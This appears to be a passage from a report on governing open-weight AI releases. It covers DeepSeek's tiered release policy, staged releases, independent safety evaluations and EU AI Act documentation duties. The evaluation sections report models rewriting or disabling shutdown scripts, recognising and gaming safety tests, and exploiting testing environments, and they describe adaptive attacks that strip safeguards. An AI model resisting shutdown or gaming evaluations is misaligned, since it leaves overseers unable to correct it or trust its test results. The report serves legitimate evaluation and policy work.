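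DeepSeek's risk policy makes release conditional on comparisons with existing models. The company published a 12-page summary of the policy on 3 December 2026. According to 赵's *Beijing News* report, *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (2026), DeepSeek's stated aim is to manage the risks of open-weight release while preserving its value, and it does not regard openness itself as a risk. A model that qualifies for the company's website does not automatically qualify for download (ChinaTechNews, *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI, It's Just Making Its Smartest Future Models*, 2026).

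The policy covers four domains. Most of the descriptions below come from *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 观察者网, and the description of loss of control comes from 赵.

| Domain | What DeepSeek looks for |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Ability to carry out large-scale attacks |
| Chemical and biological risks | Help that makes it easier to design, develop, obtain, release, spread or use such weapons |
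| Harmful manipulation | Persuasion or deception that could influence large numbers of people or powerful decision-makers |
| Loss of control | Behaviour that could stop people from reliably directing, changing or shutting down the model, such as copying itself or resisting changes to its goals |

In each domain, DeepSeek's testers ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that channel can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. 刘 reports that every model DeepSeek intends to publish must go through tests without guardrails in all four domains.

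#### The three tiers

DeepSeek compares each candidate model with the strongest downloadable model and with leading closed models. It assigns the model a tier in each domain and ignores its overall ranking. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) gives the fullest press account of the conditions.

| Tier | The model's position in a domain | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard risk assessment |
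| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below leading closed models | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, completed guardrail-free tests, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the company's ethics committee |
| L3 | Level with or above leading closed models | A red-line analysis that shows a safety margin, which DeepSeek records internally, and approval by the ethics committee |

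A red line marks an unacceptable level of risk. DeepSeek takes its red lines from the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, which Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The safety margin is the distance between a red line and the risk that remains after safeguards. For L2 models, DeepSeek prioritizes safeguards that still work after release, so it cannot rely heavily on its own website's filters.

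For each danger, assessors record the severity, the likelihood, the uncertainty and its sources, and the release's marginal and cumulative contributions to the risk. To record the cumulative contribution, they must at least consider whether many releases that each add little risk could together add a lot. If they judge the remaining risk unacceptable, DeepSeek will not go ahead with the release. It can pause, choose a different version of the model or remove the dangerous capability.

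The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. According to Yicai Global, they come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek requires the staff who run safety evaluations to be organisationally independent of those who manage releases. This protects the test results from commercial pressure better than it protects the release decision, because the committee includes people who build and sell the model. Outside experts attend only if DeepSeek invites them.

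#### Placing one model in the tiers

Suppose the makers of Larkspur, the invented model from earlier sections, adopt these rules for a much larger model, Larkspur-500B. They choose a 100-point test for each domain, where a higher score means more danger, and run every model without guardrails. All the scores are invented.

| Domain | Larkspur-500B | Strongest open-weight model | Leading closed model | Tier |
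|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 62 | 58 | 74 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological risks | 41 | 47 | 60 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 71 | 66 | 70 | L3 |
| Loss of control | 33 | 33 | 45 | L2 |

Larkspur-500B scores about 52 on average, compared with 62 for the closed model. An overall ranking would place it well behind the leading models and hide its strength at manipulation. The company cannot publish the harmless parts of a model and withhold the rest, so the L3 result means it must show a safety margin for manipulation, reduce that ability, or keep the model on its own servers.

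The L3 result depends on a single point, which could easily be due to chance. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement and sets no fixed numerical limits, so outsiders cannot tell how it would handle such a case. Since publication is irreversible, a cautious assessor would use the higher tier whenever the margin of error includes it.

If a less careful company then publishes a model that scores 65 on the hacking test, Larkspur-500B falls from L2 to L1 in that domain, although the model itself has not changed. The lower rating is correct under marginal risk, because attackers would now prefer the other model, but it lets the least cautious developer lower the requirements for all the others. DeepSeek reserves the right to stop any release with unacceptable remaining risk, but it requires a red-line analysis only from L2 upwards. A dangerous model could therefore be rated L1, and not require this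 analysis, if an even more dangerous one were already public.

#### What DeepSeek will and will not publish

DeepSeek promises a model card with every general-purpose release, and a technical report where appropriate. 程 reports that these documents will identify the model and give its version, release date, provider, architecture, input types, context length and number of weights. They will also cover distribution channels, licence terms, intended uses, known limitations, training data and the handling of personal information in that data.

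A further statement will confirm that DeepSeek assessed the model under the policy. It will name the domains covered, summarise the results, including any from outside testers, and give the main conclusions and the reasons for release. The reasons would be especially useful because most cards don't explain why the developer thought the model safe to publish. In the Larkspur-500B case, a good statement would name the comparison models, report the 71 against 70, and explain why the company believed it had a margin.

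ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek does not commit to publishing its full safety-margin analyses for the most capable models. The public would see the conclusion that a margin exists but might not see the evidence for its size. Some secrecy is reasonable for details that would help someone build a weapon, but it is harder to justify for the identity of a reference model or the size of a margin of error.

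The policy's legal safeguards also need explaining. 程 reports that the licence and acceptable use terms are supposed to cover harms in all four domains. DeepSeek publishes its weights mainly under the MIT licence, so unless it changes that licence, it will rely on a separate use policy, which has the weaknesses described earlier.

It is unclear whether DeepSeek still stands by the published text. 观察者网 noticed on 4 December that the document was no longer on the company's website, but gave no reason for its removal. Other people had saved copies. The model card for DeepSeek's next major release will be a better test of the policy, since readers can check whether it contains the promised statement.

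### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

Tse and colleagues published their framework for Concordia AI and Z.AI in November 2026, shortly before DeepSeek's policy came out. They sort models by how much risk remains after safeguards, whereas DeepSeek sorts them by comparison with other models.

| Zone | Remaining risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if people modify the model | Publish the weights with documentation, and watch for reports of problems |
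| Yellow | Tolerable only with further safeguards by the developer and hosting sites | Restrict access or widen it in stages |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend or postpone the release and reassess |

The two systems can disagree about the same model. Larkspur-500B is L3 for manipulation because it slightly outscores the leading closed model, but it could still be in the green zone if even the best models were poor manipulators. A different model could be L1 in biology and belong in the red zone, because a stronger one that should never have been released was already available. DeepSeek's comparison is easier to make, since testers can run two models and compare the scores. The zones correspond more closely to what people want to know, but assigning a model to one requires a judgement about real-world harm, which tests don't measure directly.

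Tse and colleagues would treat an open-weight model as crossing a danger threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because the developer cannot choose or supervise its users. Their threshold also depends on society's resilience to harm, so the same model could move from yellow to green in their framework if software makers became much faster at repairing flaws. The red-line analysis in DeepSeek's policy covers where people will run the model, who might cause harm and which abilities would make the harm possible, but press accounts of it do not mention resilience.

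The documents also differ on loss of control. DeepSeek tests for it before every open-weight release. Tse and colleagues include it in their red lines but not in their list of risks that openness makes worse, because they find no substantial evidence that open-weight release increases it. They intend to add it if that evidence changes. DeepSeek's choice is safer for a developer, since a model that resisted shutdown would be a serious problem whether or not its weights were open, and the developer could not update copies that people had downloaded.

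### What a staged release can reveal

Staged release widens access to a model step by step before the developer decides whether to publish its weights in full. It takes time and cooperation, which may be why Casper and colleagues found no mention of it in the documents for ten leading developers' models. DeepSeek's L2 conditions only require the company to consider staged release.

#### GPT-2 in 2019

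The best-known early case is OpenAI's GPT-2, a text generator built in four sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion weights. In February 2019 OpenAI published only the smallest, fearing that people would use the larger ones for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released the next two sizes in May and August, and the largest in November.

The delay gave researchers time to study the risk. A team at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The version with 355 million weights scored 6.07, the one with 774 million scored 6.72, and the largest scored 6.91. OpenAI said in November that it was more inclined to release the largest version because the increase over the version already public was small. This was an early marginal-risk argument, and it had the weakness described above, since the increase was more than four times as large when measured from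 the 355-million version.

OpenAI also reported that it had found no strong evidence of misuse. This was only modest reassurance, because the company could not monitor how people used downloaded copies. In August, two recent graduates of Brown University had published their own model of the same size, using about $50,000 of cloud computing. Once outsiders could build such a model, OpenAI gained less by withholding the original.

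#### GLM-5.3 in 2026

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages by model size, so each stage irreversibly released a set of weights. Z.AI instead staged access to a single model, GLM-5.3, and could have stopped before publishing any weights. Citing the model's potential for both helpful and harmful uses, the company first let vetted security partners evaluate it in controlled settings. It then widened access and offered the model through an API. It published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations and release preparations.

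This account comes from Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.AI helped to write. They do not report how long the stages lasted, what the partners found or whether any finding changed the model. A staged release can give defenders time to prepare before a capability such as GLM-5.3's ability to attack Firefox becomes widely available, but the capability remains in the published weights.

#### Evidence at each stage

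Thinking Machines describes several stages that a developer could use, and each can answer different questions.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted defenders use a hosted model | Which flaws the model finds in their systems, so that they can repair them | How attackers would use it |
| Vetted defenders fine-tune a hosted model | Whether further training produces useful defensive tools | The effect of changes that the service does not allow |
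| Vetted researchers examine the weights | How easily safeguards come off, and what the model can do without them | How many people will remove them |
| The public uses a monitored service | What kinds of misuse people attempt, and how often | What they would do unobserved and without guardrails |
| Anyone downloads the weights | Problems that users and researchers choose to report | Most private use |

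The company compares giving defenders early access to telling a software maker about a flaw before announcing it publicly. It cites Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of trusted organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that had found thousands of unknown software flaws. Fine-tuning through a hosted service is riskier than ordinary use, because customers can train the model towards misuse, but the provider can still monitor them and revoke their access.

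A lack of misuse attempts during a period of public API access does not show that a model's weights are safe. Serious attackers have good reason to avoid a service that records their requests and to wait for the weights. Frequent attempts would still be a warning.

Thinking Machines admits that it has not settled what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next, or what should stop it. Without such conditions, a staged release can simply delay a release the company has already decided on. A developer could avoid this by publishing a stopping rule before the first stage. For example, the rule might be that the developer will withhold the weights until its partners have repaired the critical flaws the model found in widely used software.

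### Open by default or closed until shown safe

Supporters of open release by default think that anyone who wants to withhold a model should have to justify doing so. Thinking Machines argues that without strong open-weight models, expertise in training and using AI could concentrate in a few laboratories, leaving everyone else less able to understand or govern the technology. Tse and colleagues add that open weights help developing regions take part in building AI. The benefits lost by withholding a model are easy to overlook, because nobody can identify the clinics that would have adopted it or the research it would have made possible. Withholding may also prevent little harm if criminals can misuse closed models and a rival is about to release a similar model.

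Developers have reason to be cautious because they cannot reverse the release of a model's weights. Suppose publishing now rather than in three months would bring benefits worth $10 million, and there is a 5% chance that further testing would uncover and prevent a harm costing $1 billion. Waiting would prevent an average of $50 million in harm, five times the benefits lost. If the chance were below 1%, publishing now would be better. Waiting would prevent less harm if a rival were likely to publish an equally dangerous model during those three months.

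Some people also worry about which country's developers release the models. *Red Lines* (2026), a US think tank's report, calls advanced Chinese AI a serious and growing threat to American national security, and counts at least seven Chinese developers of highly capable open-weight systems. When seven companies publish similar models, restraint by one makes little difference, which favours release. But seven companies can also raise the total risk faster than one, even if each adds only a little.

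The case for openness by default is convincing when a model is clearly weaker than existing downloadable ones in every dangerous domain, equally hard to run, and no easier to misuse. It is much less convincing when a model would become the best open-weight model at hacking or biology, because its developer cannot claim that equivalent weights are already available. The developer then has to show that the absolute risk is acceptable or that the benefits justify it.

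Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so withholding a model's weights would probably delay the spread of its capabilities by months. A delay of that length is valuable for a model that is good at hacking, because many software flaws can be repaired in that time. Defences against a new biological threat take longer to build, so withholding a model that could contribute to one achieves less unless other developers hold back as well.

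A developer can also try to change the model instead of the release date. According to 观察者网, Alibaba and Tencent recently announced measures to reduce the hacking abilities of their advanced models to make publishing the weights less dangerous. If this works, most users would lose nothing, but security teams would lose some of the help they hoped to get from the model. Outsiders could also try to train the missing skills back in.

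## Independent evaluation and the credibility of safety claims

Most of the evidence for releasing a model comes from the company that wants to release it. In an independent evaluation, a body other than the developer designs the tests, runs them and interprets the results. Companies use "independent" more loosely, and an evaluator can be independent in some respects but not others, so readers should ask six separate questions.

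| Question | What a developer could do if it has this control |
|---|---|
| Who pays? | Stop hiring an evaluator whose findings it dislikes |
| Who designs the tests? | Choose tests that the model will pass |
| Who runs them? | Use a safer version of the model, or repeat a test until the score improves |
| Who interprets the results? | Describe a worrying result as minor |
| Who may veto the findings? | Remove a passage or block the whole report |
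| Who publishes? | Release a favourable summary, or wait until fewer people are paying attention |

Payment is the most obvious conflict of interest, but a developer's control over publication may be more serious. An evaluator that takes a fixed fee and can publish whatever it finds is more independent than an unpaid university group that needs the developer's approval to publish. Payment still matters because an evaluator that hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. The choice of evaluator matters too, since a developer can pick one it expects to be lenient.

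### Selective disclosure and safetywashing

A developer can mislead readers by choosing which true results to publish. Suppose a company compares its model with an equally safe competitor on 20 tests. Chance alone will put each model ahead on about 10. If the company publishes only the tests on which its model scored better, every figure will be accurate, but readers will wrongly conclude that its model is safer. An evaluator can prevent this by committing to a list of tests in advance and reporting every result.

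Many developers publish no safety results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result that SemiAnalysis could match to a specific model, and only nine had one at or before launch. The companies may have tested other models without publishing the results, but readers cannot tell which ones.

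*Safetywashing* (Ren and colleagues, 2024) compared scores on safety benchmarks with measures of general ability, such as knowledge and reasoning, across dozens of models. Many of the safety scores correlated strongly with general ability and with the computing power used in training. A developer can therefore train a bigger model, get a better safety score without doing any extra safety work, and present the improvement as progress on safety. The paper calls this "safetywashing".

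Suppose Larkspur-8B scores 70% on a quiz about recognising unsafe advice and Larkspur-500B scores 85%. If other models as capable as Larkspur-500B also average 85%, the improvement shows only that the larger model is more capable. A score of 95% would be better evidence that the developer had done something to make the larger model safer.

Tests of dangerous abilities raise the opposite problem, because more capable models usually score higher on them and a higher score indicates more danger. A developer whose model is worse than its rivals at everything could present the model's weak hacking skills as a safety achievement, although the next version will probably be better at hacking unless the developer takes specific steps to prevent it.

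Outsiders can catch problems with a developer's safety claims more easily when a model's weights are public, because they can run their own tests without the developer's permission. But they usually have to wait for the release, so their findings come too late to stop it.

### Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek released V4 Pro 0813, an update to its flagship model, on 13 August 2026. About 15 weeks later, Concordia AI published an assessment that DeepSeek had commissioned. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), the two agreed the fee in advance and it did not depend on the results. Concordia AI designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results, and DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings. Stan reports in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (2026) that DeepSeek had agreed not to do so. This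 matters because, without an agreement, DeepSeek could have decided to interfere after seeing the results.

Of the six questions, only the first counts against the assessment's independence, but Concordia AI has other links to the companies involved. It wrote its framework for open-weight models jointly with Z.AI, whose GLM 5.3 was one of the comparison models, and DeepSeek takes its red lines from a framework that Concordia AI co-wrote. A reader comparing DeepSeek's model with Z.AI's should know about these links, although they don't show bias and organisations with the necessary expertise probably often have them.

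Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) describes an 84-page report with 36 evaluations: 16 of capability, 13 of propensity and 7 of resistance to attack. The comparison models were the April version of V4 Pro, GLM 5.3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's closed GPT 5.6 Sol.

| Domain | Findings on V4 Pro 0813 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | It can help users find and exploit software flaws, but cannot carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself |
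| Biological risks | It beats human baselines on some benchmarks and may lower knowledge barriers to tasks such as working out why a laboratory procedure failed |
| Chemical risks | It knows a lot of chemistry, but was not the strongest model at advanced reasoning or knowledge of hazardous compounds |
| Harmful manipulation | Its covert manipulation is easier to spot than the April version's. It avoids persuasion on harmful topics much more than that version did, but clearly less than the other models |
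| Loss of control | It has limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long periods, but it sometimes resisted being shut down |

In all five domains, the model's dangerous abilities were below those of the best closed and open-weight models, which would put it in the lowest tier of DeepSeek's December release policy. Le Monde Informatique adds that the biology results do not show that the model could help with every stage of developing a weapon.

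Concordia AI also found that V4 Pro was much safer than its predecessor but depended heavily on guardrails, without which it broke safety rules much more often. With guardrails, it was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models, though that comparison is fair only if the other models had guardrails too. When testers kept adapting their attacks to get around the safeguards, safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the domain. Guardrails improved resistance to these attacks by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest improvement in biology. Concordia AI therefore warns that a model with weaker dangerous abilities is not necessarily less risky to deploy.

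#### The shutdown test

In tests without guardrails, V4 Pro rewrote scripts intended to shut it down in 40% of relevant cases, compared with 12% with guardrails. Both figures should be treated with caution because Concordia AI checked the logs and found that the model frequently recognised it was being tested when running some standard benchmarks, including one for resistance to shutdown.

A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in real use, which would make the 40% figure too low. Or it may treat the situation as fiction and rewrite a script that it would leave alone on a company's real server, which would make the figure too high. The drop from 40% to 12% is better evidence that guardrails help, provided the model recognised the test about equally often in both conditions.

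*Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) had already reported in June that Neo Research found V4 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 could recognise safety tests. Only a few months earlier, Chinese models had almost never done so, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026).

Another Chinese evaluator, Fangcun AI, got a similar shutdown result for a different DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model disabled software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent. The figure fell to 2% when testers explicitly told the model to allow the shutdown. Fangcun's researchers concluded that the model can still put finishing a job ahead of caution, which is consistent with the drop to 2%. They also warned that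 the model often appeared to recognise the tests.

Fangcun said it had received no funding, free computing resources or special access from DeepSeek. The 39% and 40% results are close partly by luck, because the models and tests differed. Still, the evaluator that DeepSeek paid published a result as unflattering as Fangcun's, which is mild evidence that the fee did not soften the findings. An unpaid evaluator may still have an interest in the results. About a week after Fangcun's results appeared, DeepSeek's competitor Tencent launched Hy4, a model that Fangcun had helped test.

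### What an API test can establish about downloadable weights

Concordia AI based its conclusions on black-box testing through an API, so its testers could send inputs and study outputs but could not examine or change the weights. It cites this method as a reason to trust the results, and such testing does need little cooperation from a developer. But an evaluator that can afford the hardware can have full access to an open-weight model without any cooperation.

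| What testers want to know | Black-box testing through an API | Testing downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model do a dangerous task? | A success shows that it can. A failure may be a refusal or the work of a filter | Testers can remove the refusals and try again |
| How does an unmodified copy behave? | A good guide if the API runs the same weights without hidden filters or instructions | Testers can observe it directly |
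| How easily does fine-tuning undo the safeguards? | Almost no evidence | Testers can measure it |
| Did the model recognise the test? | Testers can look for clues in its answers and any reasoning the API shows | Testers can also look for signs in the model's internal workings |

Readers can therefore learn more about the weights from successes than from failures. If V4 Pro exploits a software flaw through an API, someone who downloads the same weights should be able to make it do so too. Its failure to complete an attack on a live target applies only to the model as tested, since someone could train a copy specifically for hacking. The assessment covers a model with guardrails and one without, but not this worst case.

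An evaluator can make a black-box test more convincing by running some of the same requests on a downloaded copy of the model. If the results match, readers have good reason to think that the API and the published weights behave alike.

Full access would not solve every problem with the evidence. Concordia AI saw V4 Pro sometimes search for answers directly or exploit weaknesses in the testing environment instead of solving the assigned problem. It found few exact shortcuts, but this behaviour can inflate a capability score however testers run the model.

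### The US government's evaluation of V4 Pro

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran the weights of the April version of V4 Pro itself, on cloud processors, and published the results on 1 May, about a week after the model's release. To check its setup, it first reproduced a score that DeepSeek had published for GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark. The full evaluation used nine benchmarks, which CAISI had committed to in advance, in hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two of the benchmarks used questions that are not public.

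CAISI combined the scores with a method from educational testing, which treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. Each model has an ability, *θ*, and each task has a difficulty, *δ*:

*chance of success = σ(θ − δ)*

The function *σ* converts any number into a probability, which is one half when ability equals difficulty. On CAISI's final scale, V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance of solving a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

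DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was level with leading American models released about two months earlier. CAISI put the gap at about eight months. Both sets of scores may be accurate. On GPQA-Diamond, which DeepSeek had reported, V4 Pro scored 90% against 91% for Opus 4.6. On PortBench, a private software test that CAISI built, it scored 44% against 60%. DeepSeek may have chosen benchmarks that suited its model, or the model's training data may have included material similar to the public questions. In either case, the choice of tests changed the estimated gap by about six months.

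CAISI is independent of DeepSeek but is part of the US government, which sees Chinese AI as a competitor to American AI. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, which gives readers some protection against bias. It also reported a finding in DeepSeek's favour, that V4 Pro cost less to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

The May evaluation of V4 Pro measured only ability and cost, and did not test refusals or other safeguards. NIST's earlier *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* had covered security and censorship in the company's models. A reader who knows only that the US government evaluated V4 Pro could easily assume that the evaluation covered safety.

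CAISI and Concordia AI agree that V4 Pro was behind the best models, although they tested versions released almost four months apart. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, while Concordia AI found it behind the best open-weight models in every dangerous domain. The dates explain at least part of this apparent disagreement about how V4 Pro compares with other Chinese models. NIST lists GLM-5.2 as a June release, so CAISI could not have tested it or its successor, GLM 5.3, in April.

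The two evaluations also help distinguish safety work from limited ability. On CAISI's hacking benchmark, the April version of V4 Pro solved an estimated 32% of tasks, against 71% for GPT-5.5. A model that far behind would probably be less dangerous in a cyberattack even if its developer had done nothing to make it safer. Concordia AI's tests of the model's tendencies and its resistance to attack are better evidence of DeepSeek's safety work. They show substantial improvement since April, though a determined attacker can largely undo it.

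### Outside testing before release: Tencent's Hy4

Tencent involved outside evaluators earlier. When it launched Hy4 on 4 November 2026, Tencent (2026) said the weights and system cards would follow. It published the weights with a safety evaluation card on 20 November, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026). Stan reports that two safety firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, worked with Tencent to test the model before release. The firms' findings could still have affected the decision to publish the weights, whereas Concordia AI's came too late to affect the release of V4 Pro 0813.

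Tencent, however, had more control than DeepSeek because it published the safety card itself. InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти «роззброюють» ШІ* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, states that Tencent announced at launch that its own specialists had found no sign that Hy4 posed an increased risk of hacking, and that tests had shown it could not make harmful biological experiments much easier. Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026) adds that Tencent had removed material on developing exploits, reverse engineering and penetration testing from the training data.

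These conclusions are all reassuring, while those about V4 Pro are mixed. Hy4 may be safer because of its filtered training data, or Tencent may have emphasised the good news. An outsider could check by running Concordia AI's tests on Hy4, then fine-tuning it on hacking material to see how quickly the missing skills return.

Testing can be both early and independent. A company could give an evaluator the terms DeepSeek gave Concordia AI, let it start before the weights are public, and agree in advance that the evaluator will publish its report on the day of release.

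### Correcting a card after release

Outsiders will keep finding problems after a developer publishes the card, and the developer should correct the card when they do. Suppose a university group tests Larkspur-8B's resistance to fraud requests in Spanish, a language the developer had not tried. A good correction might look like this, with invented figures.

| Part of the correction | What the developer writes |
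|---|---|
| Date | 2 December 2026 |
| Versions affected | Version 1.2. Models derived from it may have the same weakness |
| Earlier statement | "Not tested: other languages" |
| New finding | The group translated the 200 direct fraud requests into Spanish and ran them on the released weights with no filters. The model helped with 52 (26%; 95% confidence interval 20% to 32%), compared with 8 in English |
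| Developer's check | Staff repeated the test and the model helped with 48 |
| Advice | Add a filter that works in Spanish before offering the model to Spanish speakers |
| Next step | Staff will add Spanish examples to the safety training for version 1.3. Version 1.2 will not change |

The developer should leave the earlier statement visible so that people who relied on it can see what has changed. The page for CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro, for example, carries the note "Updated May 2, 2026" but doesn't explain the update, so someone who read it on 1 May cannot tell whether a score has changed.

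If the developer disagrees with an outside finding, it should link to the finding and give its reasons. When the details of a finding would help attackers, the operator of a hosted service can ask researchers to stay silent until it has fixed the problem for everyone. The developer of an open-weight model can't fix the copies that people already have, but it can state on the model card that a safeguard failed an outside test, name the tester and leave out the method. Users then know not to rely on that safeguard.

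Outsiders also need a way to report what they find. On Hugging Face, people have asked for test results to appear on the page for Hy4-preview, an earlier version of Tencent's model. These requests concern capability scores, but people could report safety findings the same way. Hugging Face also has a feature for "community-provided" results, but the label can be misleading. An automated request on the page for Tencent's Hy3 applied it to scores from the model's own card. Anyone who adds a result should therefore say who ran the test.

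Corrections also have to reach other copies of the documentation. NVIDIA published a separate page for DeepSeek's model, *deepseek ai deepseek v4 pro 0813* (2026), on its own platform 11 days after the weights appeared on Hugging Face. The page links to DeepSeek's card, but readers who don't follow the link would miss a correction made there unless NVIDIA added it too.

A developer should repeat the tests behind any corrections before it releases the next version. *Security Stress Test* (2026), by FAR.AI, found in May that DeepSeek's V4 Pro still had a weakness already known from its predecessor. DeepSeek could have found it before release by rerunning the old test, then fixed it or warned users on the new card.

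## What the law requires developers to document

Developers write most model cards and risk assessments by choice. Where the law does require documentation, the duty usually depends on how much computing power went into training the model and, in the European Union (EU), on the licence. Lawmakers measure computing power in operations, the single additions and multiplications that a processor performs. A standard formula gives a fair estimate for a language model:

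*training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens in the training data*

Training Larkspur-8B, a hypothetical model with 8 billion weights, on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) would take about 7 × 10²³ operations. The strictest duties start at 10²⁵ operations in the EU and 10²⁶ in California and New York, so the model would fall far below both thresholds.

### The EU's AI Act

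The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Models released before then, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if training it took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Larkspur-8B qualifies despite its small size. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

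The duties fall on the developer that uploads a model, not on the site that hosts it. They apply to developers anywhere in the world who supply a model in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even if the model is free. A hobbyist with no business purpose probably has no duties.

The European Commission's *Article 53*, which reproduces the Act's text as of July 2026, lists four duties. Two do not apply to models that qualify as free and open-source.

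| Duty | Who receives the document | Does it apply to a qualifying open model? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, including how the developer trained and tested the model and the results | The AI Office (the Commission's enforcement body) and national authorities, on request | No |
| Information on the model's capabilities and limitations | Companies that build the model into their own systems | No |
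| A policy for complying with copyright law | Article 53 does not require publication | Yes |
| A summary of the training content | The public | Yes |

Developers have to publish only the training summary, which contains no safety results. A developer outside the EU must normally appoint a representative there, but developers of qualifying open models are exempt from that too.

#### What counts as open

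To qualify, a developer has to let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. Apache 2.0 and MIT meet this condition. A licence fails if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires large companies to get separate permission. Llama's licence fails because companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's approval.

A licence that restricts dangerous uses can still qualify, because the Commission accepts safety terms that are proportionate to a significant risk and do not unfairly target particular users. The EU's test is looser on this point than the Open Source Initiative's. This could matter for many popular models, since Chae and colleagues found that 17.8% of the 500 most-downloaded models had customised licences with use restrictions.

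The developer also can't charge for the model, directly or indirectly. Making the model free for academic use but charging for commercial use counts as charging, and so does offering it only on a website with advertisements. The developer can sell optional support, as long as the model works without it.

Finally, the developer has to publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The Commission expects the usage information to cover inputs and outputs, capabilities, limitations, and the technical means of building the model into other systems. An exempt developer still needs something close to a short model card. But one sentence about occasional errors could count as covering "limitations", and the guidelines don't require the developer to support it with testing.

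The consultancy inno3 calls the exemption largely formal, because the copyright and training-data duties remain. It also warns of "open washing", in which companies call a model open while restricting its use, and gives Llama as an example. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences like Llama's from the exemption, but they do not stop a company from marketing its model as "open".

#### Where the exemption ends

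The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which the Act links to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will, which may be before training ends.

A developer can try to rebut the presumption with evidence that its model is well behind the most advanced ones, but its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't argue that safeguards have made a highly capable model safe. This restriction is especially apt for open-weight models, because people who download them can remove the safeguards. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are comparable to those of models above it.

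The developer of a model with systemic risk must produce all four documents, whatever the model's licence. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. These duties continue after release.

#### The Code of Practice

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice, completed in July 2025. The Code includes two documents for very different readers.

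Developers use the Model Documentation Form to record the technical information in the first two rows of the table. This includes the model's architecture, distribution channels, licence, intended uses, training process, data sources, computing power and energy use, and any earlier model from which it derives. The form marks each item for the AI Office, national authorities or companies building on the model. Authorities receive their items only on request. The Code encourages developers to consider publishing some of the information but does not require them to.

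The Safety and Security Model Report is only for models with systemic risk. The developer uses it to describe its evaluations and safeguards and explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The report goes to the AI Office, normally by the time the model enters the EU market. The public may get a summary, but only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The most informative European document about a powerful open-weight model could therefore be unavailable to almost all of the model's users.

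The Code acknowledges that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, as *Beyond the Binary*, a report for a Brussels think tank, noted soon after the Code was completed (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025). The Code puts more weight on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to companies that build on the model. Developers who do not sign the Code must show compliance in another way and can expect more requests for information.

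#### Enforcement

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine a developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff just before the powers took effect.

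The Commission can also require a developer to recall a model, but a recall would not reach the copies of open weights that people already have. Only a review before publication can prevent a given careless release, though a fine may deter later ones.

### California and New York

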